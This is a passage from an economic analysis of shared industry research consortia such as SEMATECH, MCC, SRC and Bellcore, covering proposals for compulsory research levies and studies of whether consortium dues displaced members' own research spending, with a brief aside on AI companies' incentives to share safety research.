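In SEMATECH's defense, the largest members still paid up to 15 times as much as the smallest, and a member that paid $1 million gained access to a program costing about $200 million a year. But that access was worth less to a small company with few engineers to spare, and a company that could not afford the minimum had to wait for equipment that public money had helped to develop.

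### Romer's industry boards

Romer wanted the law to make firms pay but let them choose the research. Firms that saw a common problem would petition the US secretary of commerce, who would hold a hearing to decide whether there was a genuine public need. All firms in the industry would then vote on a levy of, say, 1% of sales, with a legal maximum of about 2%. If enough agreed, every firm would have to pay, including those that had voted no. Foreign firms would vote and pay on their US sales like everyone else.

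The money would go to private, nonprofit boards instead of the government. Each firm would choose which board received its money, or split it among several. Under a 1% levy, a firm with sales of $200 million might give $1 million to a board that funded university research and $1 million to one that helped suppliers develop better machinery. Any firm dissatisfied with the boards could start another, and the industry could vote to end the levy. The boards could fund only work that benefited the whole industry, and they could not pay for research inside its firms.

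Romer reasoned that markets are better than governments at choosing commercial projects but cannot make everyone share the cost, which governments do well. He modeled the plan on American farming, where a 1937 law lets growers of a crop ask for a compulsory charge. The charge normally needs the support of two thirds of the growers, or of those who produce two thirds of the crop. About three quarters of these arrangements collected money for research, development and promotion.

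Bell Labs is a looser precedent because the companies that helped fund it did not compete with one another and mostly belonged to AT&T. These local telephone companies paid AT&T a few percent of their revenue, part of which supported the laboratory, and regulators let them recover the cost from customers. Because AT&T controlled most of them, they could not free ride. The laboratory produced the transistor and information theory, which suggests that shared payments can support basic research when the payers cannot leave.

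Romer left the most general basic research to government and aimed the boards at work between pure science and products, such as the principles of chemical engineering or software design. Even a successful board might therefore replace only part of what a large company laboratory once did.

The economist Zvi Griliches, another discussant, doubted that firms would vote for the levy, since competition would pass the benefits of shared research on to customers. Competition would also pass on much of a levy that every firm has to pay, so firms might lose little by voting yes, but they would have little reason to campaign for it. Griliches also thought firms could still free ride when choosing a board, since a small producer could send its money to a pet project and rely on the large firms to fund the important research.

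Michael Katz, whose model supports pooling under some conditions, objected that the plan needed more government involvement than Romer admitted, because someone has to decide which firms belong to an industry. Romer thought the biggest risk was that established firms would use a levy against new competitors. The steelworkers' union had proposed a charge of $5 a ton to cover pension and health costs at large steel companies, which would have made the newer minimills subsidize their rivals. Romer's rules would have barred boards from shifting costs this way and let minimills send their levy to their own board.

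### A research requirement for power companies

Morgan and Tierney proposed a law requiring all companies that supplied or transported electricity or gas to invest in basic technology research as a standard cost of doing business. Competition was then spreading through the American power industry, whose private firms had cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996.

A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity would raise about $1 billion a year. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would pay $3.30. Because every supplier would face the same requirement, none could undercut the others by dropping its research.

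Companies could meet the requirement by paying EPRI, the Gas Research Institute or another nonprofit research body, so most of the money would never enter the US Treasury. Those that did not want to choose could pay into a fund for basic technology and environmental research at federal agencies. A board of experts appointed by the president would decide which programs qualified. Morgan and Tierney also supported a tax credit of at least 20% for contributions to research consortia, but did not expect it to be enough by itself.

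Their plan differed from Romer's in two ways that matter for basic research. Romer's levy needed the industry's consent, which firms could withdraw at a later vote, while Morgan and Tierney's would come from legislation. Romer also let firms decide how practical the research should be. Morgan and Tierney wanted the law to specify long-term research in the public interest, because they had seen that a compulsory charge does not guarantee such research. California had begun to collect about $62 million a year from electricity customers for public-interest research, but the program was due for review after four years and spent the money mainly on projects that could show results by then.

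### The politics of levies and public money

A levy is still a tax, and opponents will treat it as one even if it costs each customer only a few dollars. Once a charge exists, other causes compete for the money. States used or considered charges on electricity to subsidize low-income customers, energy efficiency and renewable power as well as research. President Clinton's proposal for a $3 billion annual program included demonstrations of new technology but did not mention basic technology research.

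Matching funds from the ordinary budget expose a consortium to politicians' priorities. Romer reported that the research money Congress assigned to specific recipients without scientific review grew from $9 million in 1982 to $707 million in 1992. Cohen and Noll described the same pressure on the Technology Reinvestment Program, which paid half the cost of projects with both military and civilian uses. Lawmakers initially reserved over a quarter of its 1994 budget for projects they had chosen.

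Public support can also end abruptly. Cohen and Noll expected the political coalition behind these programs to weaken, because failed projects would embarrass it and successful ones would make enemies among the firms that lost business. In the mid-1990s, critics in Congress demanded an end to the Technology Reinvestment Program and several other programs, though Issues in Science and Technology's *From Technology Politics to Technology Policy* reports that the most extreme demands failed.

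A National Academy of Sciences panel proposed an independent technology corporation with a $5 billion endowment, which could protect research from annual budget fights. Romer calculated that the endowment would yield only about $250 million a year, while IBM and General Motors each spent $5 billion or more on research and development. He expected the corporation to need more money from Congress, which would make it responsive to legislators from the beginning.

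### Where the views part

The competing arguments lead to different expectations about the record of actual consortia.

| | If voluntary pooling is enough | If pooling cannot replace lost research | If pooling needs a levy or public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| What consortia work on | General research that many members can use | Equipment, standards and other work with quick results | Long-term research where the funding rules protect it |
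| Whether they add research | Shared work makes up for members' cuts | Members cut their own research and struggle to use the shared work | Compulsory or public funding adds research that members would not pay for voluntarily |
| Whether funding lasts | Members keep paying when profits fall | Members leave or cut their dues | Funding lasts as long as the law or subsidy does |

Economists who agree on all of this could still disagree about AI safety. A serious accident at one AI company could damage public trust in all of them, so companies may benefit from their rivals' safety research and have less reason to keep their own findings secret. That makes cooperation easier than in ordinary product research, but it also makes free riding more tempting, because a company that pays nothing would still benefit.

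Some safety research also makes an AI system more reliable and easier to sell, so companies may want to keep those findings to themselves. Even when researchers publish a safety method, a company needs staff who can adapt it to its own systems. A company that closes its safety team might therefore get little from the research it helps fund.

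## What SEMATECH, MCC, SRC and Bellcore chose to research

Of the four consortia, only SRC and Bellcore kept up much basic research. SRC paid universities for research that could take many years to reach a product. Bellcore, whose owners did not compete with one another, did some basic research alongside a much larger business in software and technical standards. MCC began with long-term computer research and moved towards work that would produce results sooner. SEMATECH spent most of its money on a chip factory and chipmaking machines.

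### Why chip makers formed SEMATECH

Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of chips in 1985, according to the General Accounting Office's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that Japanese plants got 98% of their wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are made, to the end of the production line, while American plants managed 80 to 90%. Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment. Moore thought American firms were excellent at developing new devices but not good at manufacturing them.

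Spillovers help to explain why chip makers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on research to improve manufacturing. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a Congressional Budget Office study, argued that rivals could copy manufacturing improvements relatively easily, so firms preferred to invest in new chips with proprietary designs.

Research can have large spillovers without being basic. SEMATECH's founders planned to start by improving current commercial practice, not by developing entirely new materials or technology. Federal agencies already spent $400 million to $500 million a year on semiconductor research, but most of it went to technologies that had only military uses or were far from commercial use. SEMATECH was therefore meant to fill a gap in engineering.

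Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987. Congress allowed the Defense Department to match their contributions with up to $100 million a year, for a total budget of about $200 million. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and could leave on two years' notice. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

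The founders also tried to stop companies from waiting to see whether the consortium worked, by making late joiners pay dues for every year since the start. Moore said that essentially no new American companies joined. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had stayed out, and most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum. These companies were not free-riding much, since they had generally gained slight benefits at most from SEMATECH's research.

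### A factory that rivals would not share

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It would build a factory in Austin, Texas, where engineers could develop and test better ways of making chips. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, lists the targets: circuits with features 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) wide in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993. These were difficult engineering goals with fixed dates, unlike the open-ended chemistry that Du Pont had paid Carothers to do.

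Moore recalled that some SEMATECH members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH's engineers found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, but its charter barred it from making chips for sale, so it had no use for that many.

Rivalry among the members was a deeper problem. Making a chip took more than a hundred steps, and engineers had often mastered them by experiment, without a full scientific explanation. A firm's detailed process was therefore valuable and hard to copy. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, conclude that SEMATECH changed its agenda mainly because members were reluctant to share their processes.

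Accounts differ on whether SEMATECH's members held back their best engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that they did. Members' technical executives told GAO that the engineers on loan were of high or very high quality, but these executives helped oversee SEMATECH and had some reason to praise it. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, many members sent their most talented people, partly because SEMATECH's first two chief executives pressed them to.

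### From the factory to the equipment makers

In early 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH's managers feared that these suppliers would not survive, so they began to move money from the consortium's own factory to companies that made chip-making machines. Rivals could also agree on this more easily, because a member could buy a better machine without telling the others how it would use it.

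In 1991 about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier, according to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. GAO put all outside research at about 48% of the 1991 budget, while the Los Angeles Times put the equipment programs alone above 60%. Both figures far exceed the original plan, which left less than 20% for all outside work. By 1992 SEMATECH's factory was using only about 60% of its capacity, and the consortium had surplus equipment that had cost $55.2 million.

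GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) gives the fullest account of SEMATECH's spending. The largest effort was in lithography, the step that transfers a circuit's pattern onto the chip. SEMATECH spent $145 million on it from 1988 to 1992, mostly with two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. By 1991 Japanese firms had more than 80% of the world market for lithography machines. GAO found that the two American firms had closed the technical gap, but GCA later shut down, after SEMATECH had invested $75 million in it. CSIS calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

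Some of the most successful projects were cheap and simple. Silicon Valley Group was developing 28 subsystems for one machine at once because several chip makers wanted different features. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems by need and made the top ten the standard version, which cut nine months from the work. SEMATECH also let members anonymously compare about 50 measures of factory performance. One member found it was paying the most for electricity and used the figures to get a lower rate.

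Basic research received much less. SEMATECH spent $990 million from 1988 to 1992, including the amount budgeted for 1992. About $43 million, or 4%, went to 11 Centers of Excellence, which did basic research on chip manufacturing at universities and national laboratories. The table shows GAO's breakdown of the $287 million SEMATECH spent on outside research and development.

| Area | Outside spending, 1988–92 ($ million) |
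|---|---|
| Lithography | 108.0 |
| Centers of Excellence and national laboratories | 55.9 |
| Metal wiring inside chips | 53.0 |
| Computer control of factories | 25.4 |
| Preventing contamination | 12.8 |
| Furnaces and implanting equipment | 7.5 |
| Other | 24.4 |

SEMATECH's managers wanted to keep its research short-term. In 1992 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the federal grant, proposed to replace it with funding for individual projects that met the military's needs. SEMATECH officials worried that this would move them away from technologies that members could use in two or three years and towards research that nobody would apply until ten years after a project ended. DARPA had been uneasy when SEMATECH turned from longer-term research to equipment. But Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to change the program and left the choice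 of projects to the firms, so public money did not make SEMATECH's research basic.

A National Science Foundation grant abstract in the grant database Grantome similarly describes SEMATECH as a poor example for competitors that want to do long-term research together, because its work was mainly one-to-three-year projects to help equipment suppliers.

SEMATECH may still have been a good investment. The share of chips that passed their final test on the wafer rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991 at American firms, and from 75% to 93% at Japanese ones, so the gap narrowed from 15 points to 9. An industry research firm credited SEMATECH for this. American chip makers' loss of market share also slowed or stopped, but GAO could not tell how much of that was due to SEMATECH.

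### Why LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead.

LSI Logic and Harris told GAO they had joined SEMATECH for better manufacturing methods that would raise yields (the share of chips that work) and cut costs. They wanted more help with their existing factories and were less interested in helping suppliers develop the next generation of machines. Neither had received the returns it expected. Micron did not answer GAO's questions, so there is less evidence about its motives, but none of the three companies is known to have left because SEMATECH did too little basic research.

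The new agenda also made membership less exclusive. At first, equipment makers that worked with SEMATECH could sell the resulting machines only to members for a year. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced this restriction with a right for members to order and receive the machines first, because the suppliers needed customers around the world, including members' Japanese competitors. The change increased spillovers and gave firms less reason to pay for membership, although the three companies' recorded complaints were about the choice of research.

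Most of the companies that stayed were satisfied. Six told GAO they were breaking even or getting back more than they paid, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had at least broken even for the first time in 1991. One of the six, NCR, said it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH. Intel believed better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, while its dues and other investments were about $17 million a year. These are the companies' own estimates, but they help explain why most members were willing to keep paying for shared engineering.

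### After the federal money ended

GAO asked SEMATECH's members in 1992 whether they would pay more if the federal contribution fell from $100 million to $80 million a year. Ten of the twelve remaining members said or indicated that they would not. Texas Instruments said it would have to cut other work, such as new product development, and AT&T said the money would come from its own research projects. But members wanted Congress to renew the grant, so they had a reason to sound unwilling.

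Federal funding for SEMATECH stopped by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, after a total of about $850 million. Flamm and Wang report that members then contributed more than they had before. Tech Monitor put SEMATECH's budget at around $140 million in 1998. If members had been paying about $100 million of the earlier $200 million budget, private money had replaced less than half of the lost subsidy, and some of that money came from new foreign members.

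SEMATECH originally admitted only American-owned companies, but in 1995 it formed a project with foreign chip makers to prepare the industry to replace the standard 200-millimeter wafer with one 300 millimeters across. Larger wafers hold more chips but require new machines throughout the factory.

Single companies had led earlier moves to larger wafers. Intel led the move to 150-millimeter wafers and IBM the move to 200. Ham and colleagues describe how the leader bought or made test wafers, subsidized the development of new equipment and promised to buy the machines. Both companies concluded that having the new equipment first was not worth the expense. Intel took two years longer than expected to reach full production in its first 150-millimeter factory. Developing the machines for 300-millimeter wafers was likely to cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous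 generation, and no company would lead the change alone.

Thirteen companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan shared the task, starting with an 18-month project that cost each of them about $2 million. They tested new machines and agreed on standards before the change to larger wafers began. Factories had used ten different systems for carrying 200-millimeter wafers. The companies and a parallel Japanese consortium agreed to accept only two for the larger size.

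In this case a consortium took over part of the work that single firms had given up because they could not keep enough of the benefit. Early plans had included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the companies chose a much cheaper project that tested machines and did not pay suppliers to develop them. The work also had a clear product in view. This is good evidence that rivals can share expensive engineering, but it does not show that they would share research with no known use.

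### SEMATECH's last years

Foreign firms became full partners in International SEMATECH in 1998, and the original consortium took that name the next year. The wider membership made it harder to agree on research. Motorola, which was paying $20 million a year, gave notice in 1998 that it would leave unless the program better matched its interests, and it blamed the new members for the change in priorities. National Semiconductor had left the year before. Tech Monitor reported that SEMATECH was struggling to find subjects on which its members did not compete, because they were still reluctant to share their processes.

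SEMATECH responded by letting companies join only part of its program. Micron rejoined in 2007, but only for projects to reduce manufacturing costs, which a spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) were a better match for its business. Partial membership can keep a company paying, but it also lets the company avoid research it does not expect to use soon.

State governments became important funders of SEMATECH, which received large subsidies from Texas and New York. *Chip Consortium Plans $600M UAlbany Expansion (2007)* describes an agreement to expand its work at a university site in Albany, New York. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* reports that Intel confirmed in March 2015 that it had left the consortium. Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC then left, and in May SEMATECH became part of the State University of New York Polytechnic Institute.

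A former member, whom the magazine did not name, blamed the move to state funding for reducing the members' authority. Another explanation is that mergers and rising costs had left fewer companies making the most advanced chips, so SEMATECH had fewer possible members. Chip makers no longer thought SEMATECH was the best place for shared research, though they were still interested in doing it. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all belonged to IMEC, a rival research organization in Belgium.

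### MCC's retreat from long-term research

MCC began with much longer-term research. American computer and chip companies founded it in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program to develop a new kind of computer. By the late 1980s, MCC was spending roughly $65 million a year, most of it from members. One of its projects, Cyc, began in 1984 and aimed to give computers common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts and rules. Its leader expected this to take about ten years, so a company under pressure would have found it hard to justify alone.

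The National Academy of Sciences' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes a tension, dating from MCC's founding, between consortia set up for long-term research and members that want quicker commercial returns. MCC's managers divided its large programs into smaller projects that companies could pay for separately, and added work on information networks and telecommunications. Cyc became a separate company in 1994. MCC stopped operating in 2001, according to a table of consortia in the trade magazine PCD&F.

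MCC is evidence that rivals will start ambitious research together without a large subsidy, but also that such research is hard to protect once members can choose which research to buy. It is weaker evidence about whether consortia can replace a single firm's basic research, because IBM, which had the industry's leading laboratories, never joined, and MCC seems mainly to have offered smaller companies research they could not have afforded before.

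### Bellcore and the end of the telephone monopoly

Bellcore inherited much of its research from Bell Labs. AT&T kept Bell Labs when it gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, but part of the technical staff moved to Bellcore, which the seven new regional companies owned together. Bellcore's budget was about $1 billion a year, far more than SEMATECH's and MCC's combined. Most of it paid for technical standards and the software that ran the telephone networks.

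Bellcore's smaller research division worked much as Bell Labs had. Its mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists published widely, often on subjects with no obvious use for a telephone company. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how linking records in a chain could prove when a digital document was created. The inventor of Bitcoin later built on the idea. Bellcore therefore came closer than SEMATECH or MCC to a traditional company laboratory.

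Bellcore's owners were unusually well placed to pay for research. They were regulated monopolies in separate territories, with steady income from telephone customers. These conditions were close to those under which Linda Cohen expected voluntary research agreements to work.

The regional companies decided in 1995 to sell Bellcore, as they prepared to enter one another's markets, and a 1996 law opened local telephone service to competition. Science Applications International Corporation, a technology contractor, completed the purchase in 1997. The timing suggests that rivalry weakened the owners' interest in a shared laboratory, but several of them had also built their own technical staffs and needed Bellcore less. Either way, Bellcore is a poor precedent for an industry where firms cut research because of competition.

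### Why SRC kept a longer horizon

SRC has paid for university research since 1982, even though its members competed with one another and many also belonged to SEMATECH. In the late 1980s, SRC's budget was around $30 million a year, a small fraction of SEMATECH's.

One likely reason is that university research did not require members to reveal their manufacturing processes. A professor can study how electrons behave in a new material without knowing how Intel or Motorola runs its factories, so members' secrecy, which had spoiled SEMATECH's first plan, mattered less.

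University grants also have an early benefit, even when the research takes many years. If a company helps pay for a student's four-year doctorate on a new kind of transistor, the transistor may never work, but the company can hire an engineer who understands the field. These engineers also help member companies use later findings. MCC had no comparable supply of trained graduates to offer impatient members.

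The companies could also divide the work between the two bodies. SRC administered SEMATECH's Centers of Excellence, so a company that wanted help with next year's machines could turn to SEMATECH without asking SRC to change its program. Low dues and public co-funding probably also helped SRC. It had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

SRC is also the clearest case of a consortium doing basic research that its members had largely given up. For decades, engineers had made chips faster and cheaper by shrinking the silicon transistor, but by the early 2000s they could see limits to this. In 2005 SRC's Nanoelectronics Research Initiative began funding research on entirely different devices that might replace the silicon transistor. Khan (2017) notes in *Scaling Moore's Wall* that the search required basic research, which had largely moved out of the industry's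 own laboratories. Companies and state governments jointly funded the university centers, and many of the researchers had never worked with SRC before.

By 2017 nobody had found a successor to the silicon transistor. Failure is normal in basic research, so this does not mean the companies were wrong to pay for it. But Khan concluded that existing institutions, including the new initiative, might not be able to solve the problem. The initiative did support basic research, but it is harder to argue that it restored as much as the companies had once done.

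A shortage of money also cannot fully explain why the companies had left this work to others. The ten largest chip makers spent $31.8 billion, or 16.9% of their sales, on research and development in 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Moore argued that companies left the work to others because they could not capture the full benefit of risky, long-term research and could no longer afford large central laboratories for it. He thought SEMATECH had been a very good investment but still considered government indispensable for long-term basic research.

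SRC now relies partly on public partners for its most ambitious work. In January 2023, it and DARPA began JUMP 2.0, a program of university research centers that was due to run through 2027.

### The CHIPS Act's research consortium

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52 billion for the American chip industry, including about $11 billion for semiconductor research and development. It also ordered the creation of the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private consortium that many observers compared with SEMATECH. CSIS expected the consortium to have a central facility, a network of regional research centers and a much larger budget than SEMATECH's.

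The center's planners wanted it to help new technologies move from the country's basic research into its chip factories. This task was closer to SEMATECH's than to SRC's, even though the center would have enough public money to fund a great deal of basic research. CSIS also recommended that it borrow engineers from its members, as SEMATECH had done, and warned that this would work only if companies sent their best people.

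The center had little time to show what research its members would choose. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the center, arguing that the previous administration had set up Natcast unlawfully.

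## Whether consortium research adds to members' own research or displaces it

Members may pay their consortium dues by cutting their own research, so a consortium's budget does not show how much research an industry gains. Suppose a chip maker spends $100 million a year on research and then joins SEMATECH for $5 million. If its total research spending, dues included, rises to $105 million, the dues are all additional research spending. If the total stays at $100 million, the company has cut its own research by $5 million to pay the dues. If the total falls to $90 million, it has cut its own research by $15 million, perhaps because SEMATECH now does that work.

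### Commitment and sharing

Irwin and Klenow used members' total research spending to compare two explanations of SEMATECH's effect. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, chip makers had neglected research that would mostly help other firms, and joining SEMATECH bound them to pay for more of it. Their total spending would rise by at most the 1% of sales they paid in dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the companies had been duplicating one another's work. Once SEMATECH did that work for all of them, each could cut its own research by more than its dues, so total spending would fall.

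The hypotheses also have different implications for public funding. Research that helps everyone encourages free riding, so if SEMATECH did such research, something else must explain why companies joined. Irwin and Klenow pointed to the federal match and to members' early access to new equipment. If SEMATECH simply saved its members money, they had good reason to set it up without a subsidy, though they would still need a minimum contribution to prevent members from paying almost nothing.

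To work out how far spending might fall, Irwin and Klenow defined what a member can draw on:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ)θ × pooled contributions

Pooled contributions are the sum of all members' dues. The subsidy rate λ is 1 when the government matches the dues dollar for dollar. θ is the value to one member of a dollar of consortium research, relative to a dollar of its own research. If θ is 0.1, a dollar of consortium research is worth as much to that member as ten cents of its own. A member with a low θ may leave.

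Suppose there are 14 members of equal size and each pays 1% of its sales. Their dues add up to 14% of one member's sales, and the federal match raises this to 28%. The consortium's research is then worth 28θ percent of sales to each member. If it is a perfect substitute for the member's own research, the member can cut its own work by that much and still know as much as before. It also has to pay its dues, so its total spending falls by

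28θ − 1 percent of sales

The member cuts its own research by the full amount it gets from the consortium because the consortium has not changed the value of additional knowledge. If effective research was worth having only up to $100 million before, that limit still holds, and the company now gets part of the $100 million from SEMATECH.

### The estimated cut in research

Irwin and Klenow compared the research intensity of members and non-members, using 689 yearly observations of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample contained only 6 of SEMATECH's 14 original members: Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic. The other eight, including IBM and AT&T, were not mainly chip companies.

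Members' research intensity averaged 10.5% before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards. Among non-members it rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. Some of that rise could have come from new firms that did a lot of research, so Irwin and Klenow compared each firm with its own past. They also controlled for the firm's age, its research intensity the year before, and industry-wide conditions in each year.

By one estimate, SEMATECH membership lowered firms' research spending as a share of sales by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, with 1.4 as a rough middle figure. In 1991 the six members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. On this estimate, they would have spent about $300 million more without SEMATECH, so the consortium reduced research spending in the whole sample by 9%.

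If 28θ − 1 equals 1.4, then θ is about 0.09, which means a dollar of SEMATECH research was worth about 9 cents of a member's own research to each member. Because all 14 members could use the same research, that dollar could replace about $1.20 of their own research in total. Each member could cut its own research by 2.4% of sales, pay 1% of sales in dues, and lose no effective research.

Much of this saving would have come from the government. Without its matching funds, SEMATECH's research would have been worth 1.2% of sales to each member, barely more than the dues.

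However, the calculation assumes that all members were the same size and paid the full 1%. The six in the sample had average sales of about $3.5 billion, and none paid more than $15 million a year. For the six to save $300 million in total from a consortium that spent about $200 million, each dollar of its research must have been worth roughly 25 to 33 cents to each of them. Even half the budget would then have replaced at least $25 million of research for a company that paid $15 million. On these figures, the large members had reason to keep paying without a subsidy, as most of them later did.

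Research intensity can also fall because sales rise. Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales relative to non-members', far more than a research saving of 1.4% could explain. They noted that the industry was also benefiting from a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift from memory chips to microprocessors. If these changes raised members' sales more than non-members', research would have fallen as a share of members' sales even without cuts. However, the result held when they left out Intel, the leading microprocessor maker.

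Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research spending. Of the five that answered, two said it had let them spend less, and three said it had made no difference, meaning that their dues came out of an unchanged research budget.

### Flamm and Wang's reanalysis

When Flamm and Wang reran some of the original data and program code, they could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that the article had swapped the columns for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One of the sales estimates was also wrong. Irwin and Klenow had printed a fall of 1.04 percentage points, but the correct figure was 0.01.

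That estimate weighted every firm equally. Weighting them by assets gave a fall of 1.53 points, and this figure held up. The answer therefore depends heavily on the weights. One possible reason is that the largest members made the largest cuts, but six companies are too few to establish this.

Many of the comparison firms were also too different from SEMATECH's members to show what a company like Intel would have spent without the consortium. Only 11 of the 71 firms made a broad range of chips, including all six SEMATECH members in the sample. Another 27 made a narrower range, 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 11 made simple devices such as single transistors. The remaining 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

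Flamm and Wang narrowed the sample to more similar firms, then added 46 others and extended the data to 1998. The table shows the estimated change in members' research intensity, in percentage points.

| Firms compared | Data to | All firms count equally | Firms weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71, as published | 1993 | −1.04 | −1.53 |
| Original 71, recalculated | 1993 | −0.01 | −1.53 |
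| Broad-range chip makers only | 1993 | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| Broad- and narrow-range chip makers | 1993 | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| The same, plus chip designers | 1993 | +0.07 | −1.21 |
| Broad-range chip makers only | 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
| Broad- and narrow-range chip makers | 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |
| The same, plus chip designers | 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

All the weighted estimates show a fall, which gives some support to Irwin and Klenow. The unweighted estimates range from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5 and are very imprecise. The estimate of −3.96, for example, has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is compatible with a large fall, no change or a substantial rise.

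Using last year's research intensity to predict this year's also biases the results when the data cover few years for each firm. Flamm and Wang tried a method that avoids this bias, but its estimates were usually too uncertain to distinguish the effect from zero.

Companies also adjust their research budgets gradually, so the first year's change may be smaller than the eventual one. For broad- and narrow-range chip makers up to 1993, the weighted first-year fall of 1.52 points implies an eventual fall of about 2.3 points.

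Some research may have moved to companies outside the main sample. SEMATECH paid equipment makers to develop better machines, so in a study of chip makers alone, a transfer of research could look like a reduction. Flamm and Wang therefore looked separately at equipment and materials suppliers. In their main estimates, research spending as a share of sales was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher for suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH, but again Flamm and Wang could not rule out an effect of zero.

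One statistical study concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but expressed strong reservations about how well its model fit the industry.

### Why a fall in spending does not settle the question

Even a precise estimate of the fall in spending would not have shown that sharing was SEMATECH's main purpose, because spending can also fall under commitment. Flamm and Wang point out that firms that commit to joint research can agree to do less of it when spillovers are small, as they do in the duopoly model with β below 1/2.

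Whether a consortium adds to its members' own research or reduces it also depends on which projects they would have carried out without it. In Flamm and Wang's example of shared preliminary work, neither company would have started alone, so sharing raises each one's research spending from nothing to $60 million. If each final project brought in $100 million instead of $80 million, each company would have been willing to do everything alone for $90 million, and sharing the same preliminary work would cut its spending to $60 million.

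This matters for companies whose margins are shrinking. If expected revenue falls from $100 million to $80 million, the two companies will no longer do the research separately, but they will still do it if they can share the early stages. Pooling then preserves research that would otherwise be abandoned, unless expected revenue falls below $60 million.

If sharing makes members more profitable, it may attract new firms that do their own research, so the industry's total spending on research could rise even while each established member spends less. Irwin and Klenow's method would not detect this, because it only compares members with non-members. If SEMATECH led non-members to spend more, the increase would appear in that comparison as a fall in members' spending.

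### What SEMATECH was worth to its members

Flamm and Wang summarize two other studies of benefits rather than research budgets. Link, Teece and Finan (1996) calculated members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. They did not try to measure the effect on members' own research or the return to society.

A sample of finished projects will over-represent short ones. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research and development funds went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. If SEMATECH had begun a ten-year study of a new material in 1988, the study could not have appeared in the sample, however valuable its results.

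SEMATECH itself made much larger claims. *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, in Silicon Semiconductor, reported that when the consortium had been operating for nearly 20 years, one of its strategists told a conference that members were earning 540% a year on their investment. That figure came from the organization that collected the dues, in a speech promoting its approach to other industries.

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, Horrigan instead used investors' judgments, examining how companies' share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Members that both made chips and built products with them, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, gained strongly, while those that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices, gained little. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members benefited, as one would expect if SEMATECH's findings leaked.

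Price competition could explain this pattern. If better manufacturing makes chips cheaper for every producer to make, companies that sell chips may have to pass the saving on to their customers, while IBM used some of its chips itself and could keep the saving. A consortium in a commoditized industry may therefore do useful research and still leave its members with little extra profit to spend on more research.

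Horrigan's result also reveals a gap in the spending studies. The members that gained most in his study did not count as semiconductor firms in Irwin and Klenow's data, so these estimates don't show whether IBM or AT&T cut their own research. Both had large laboratories, so they are especially important for judging whether consortium research displaces members' own.

### Japan's consortia

Japan offers many more cases. Its best-known consortium was the VLSI project, named after very-large-scale integration, which means putting huge numbers of components on one chip. The National Academies' *21st Century Innovation Systems for Japan and the United States* (2009) attributes America's more aggressive semiconductor policy in part to such projects. According to Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, the project ran from 1975 to 1985 and cost 130 billion yen ($591 million), with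 22% of the money coming from the government. All of Japan's major chip makers took part.

Japanese chip makers led the world after the project, but we cannot tell from a single success what they would have achieved without it. Sakakibara collected records of 237 government-sponsored consortia from 1959 to 1992, with 1,171 participating companies, and found no clear link between consortia and an industry's competitiveness.

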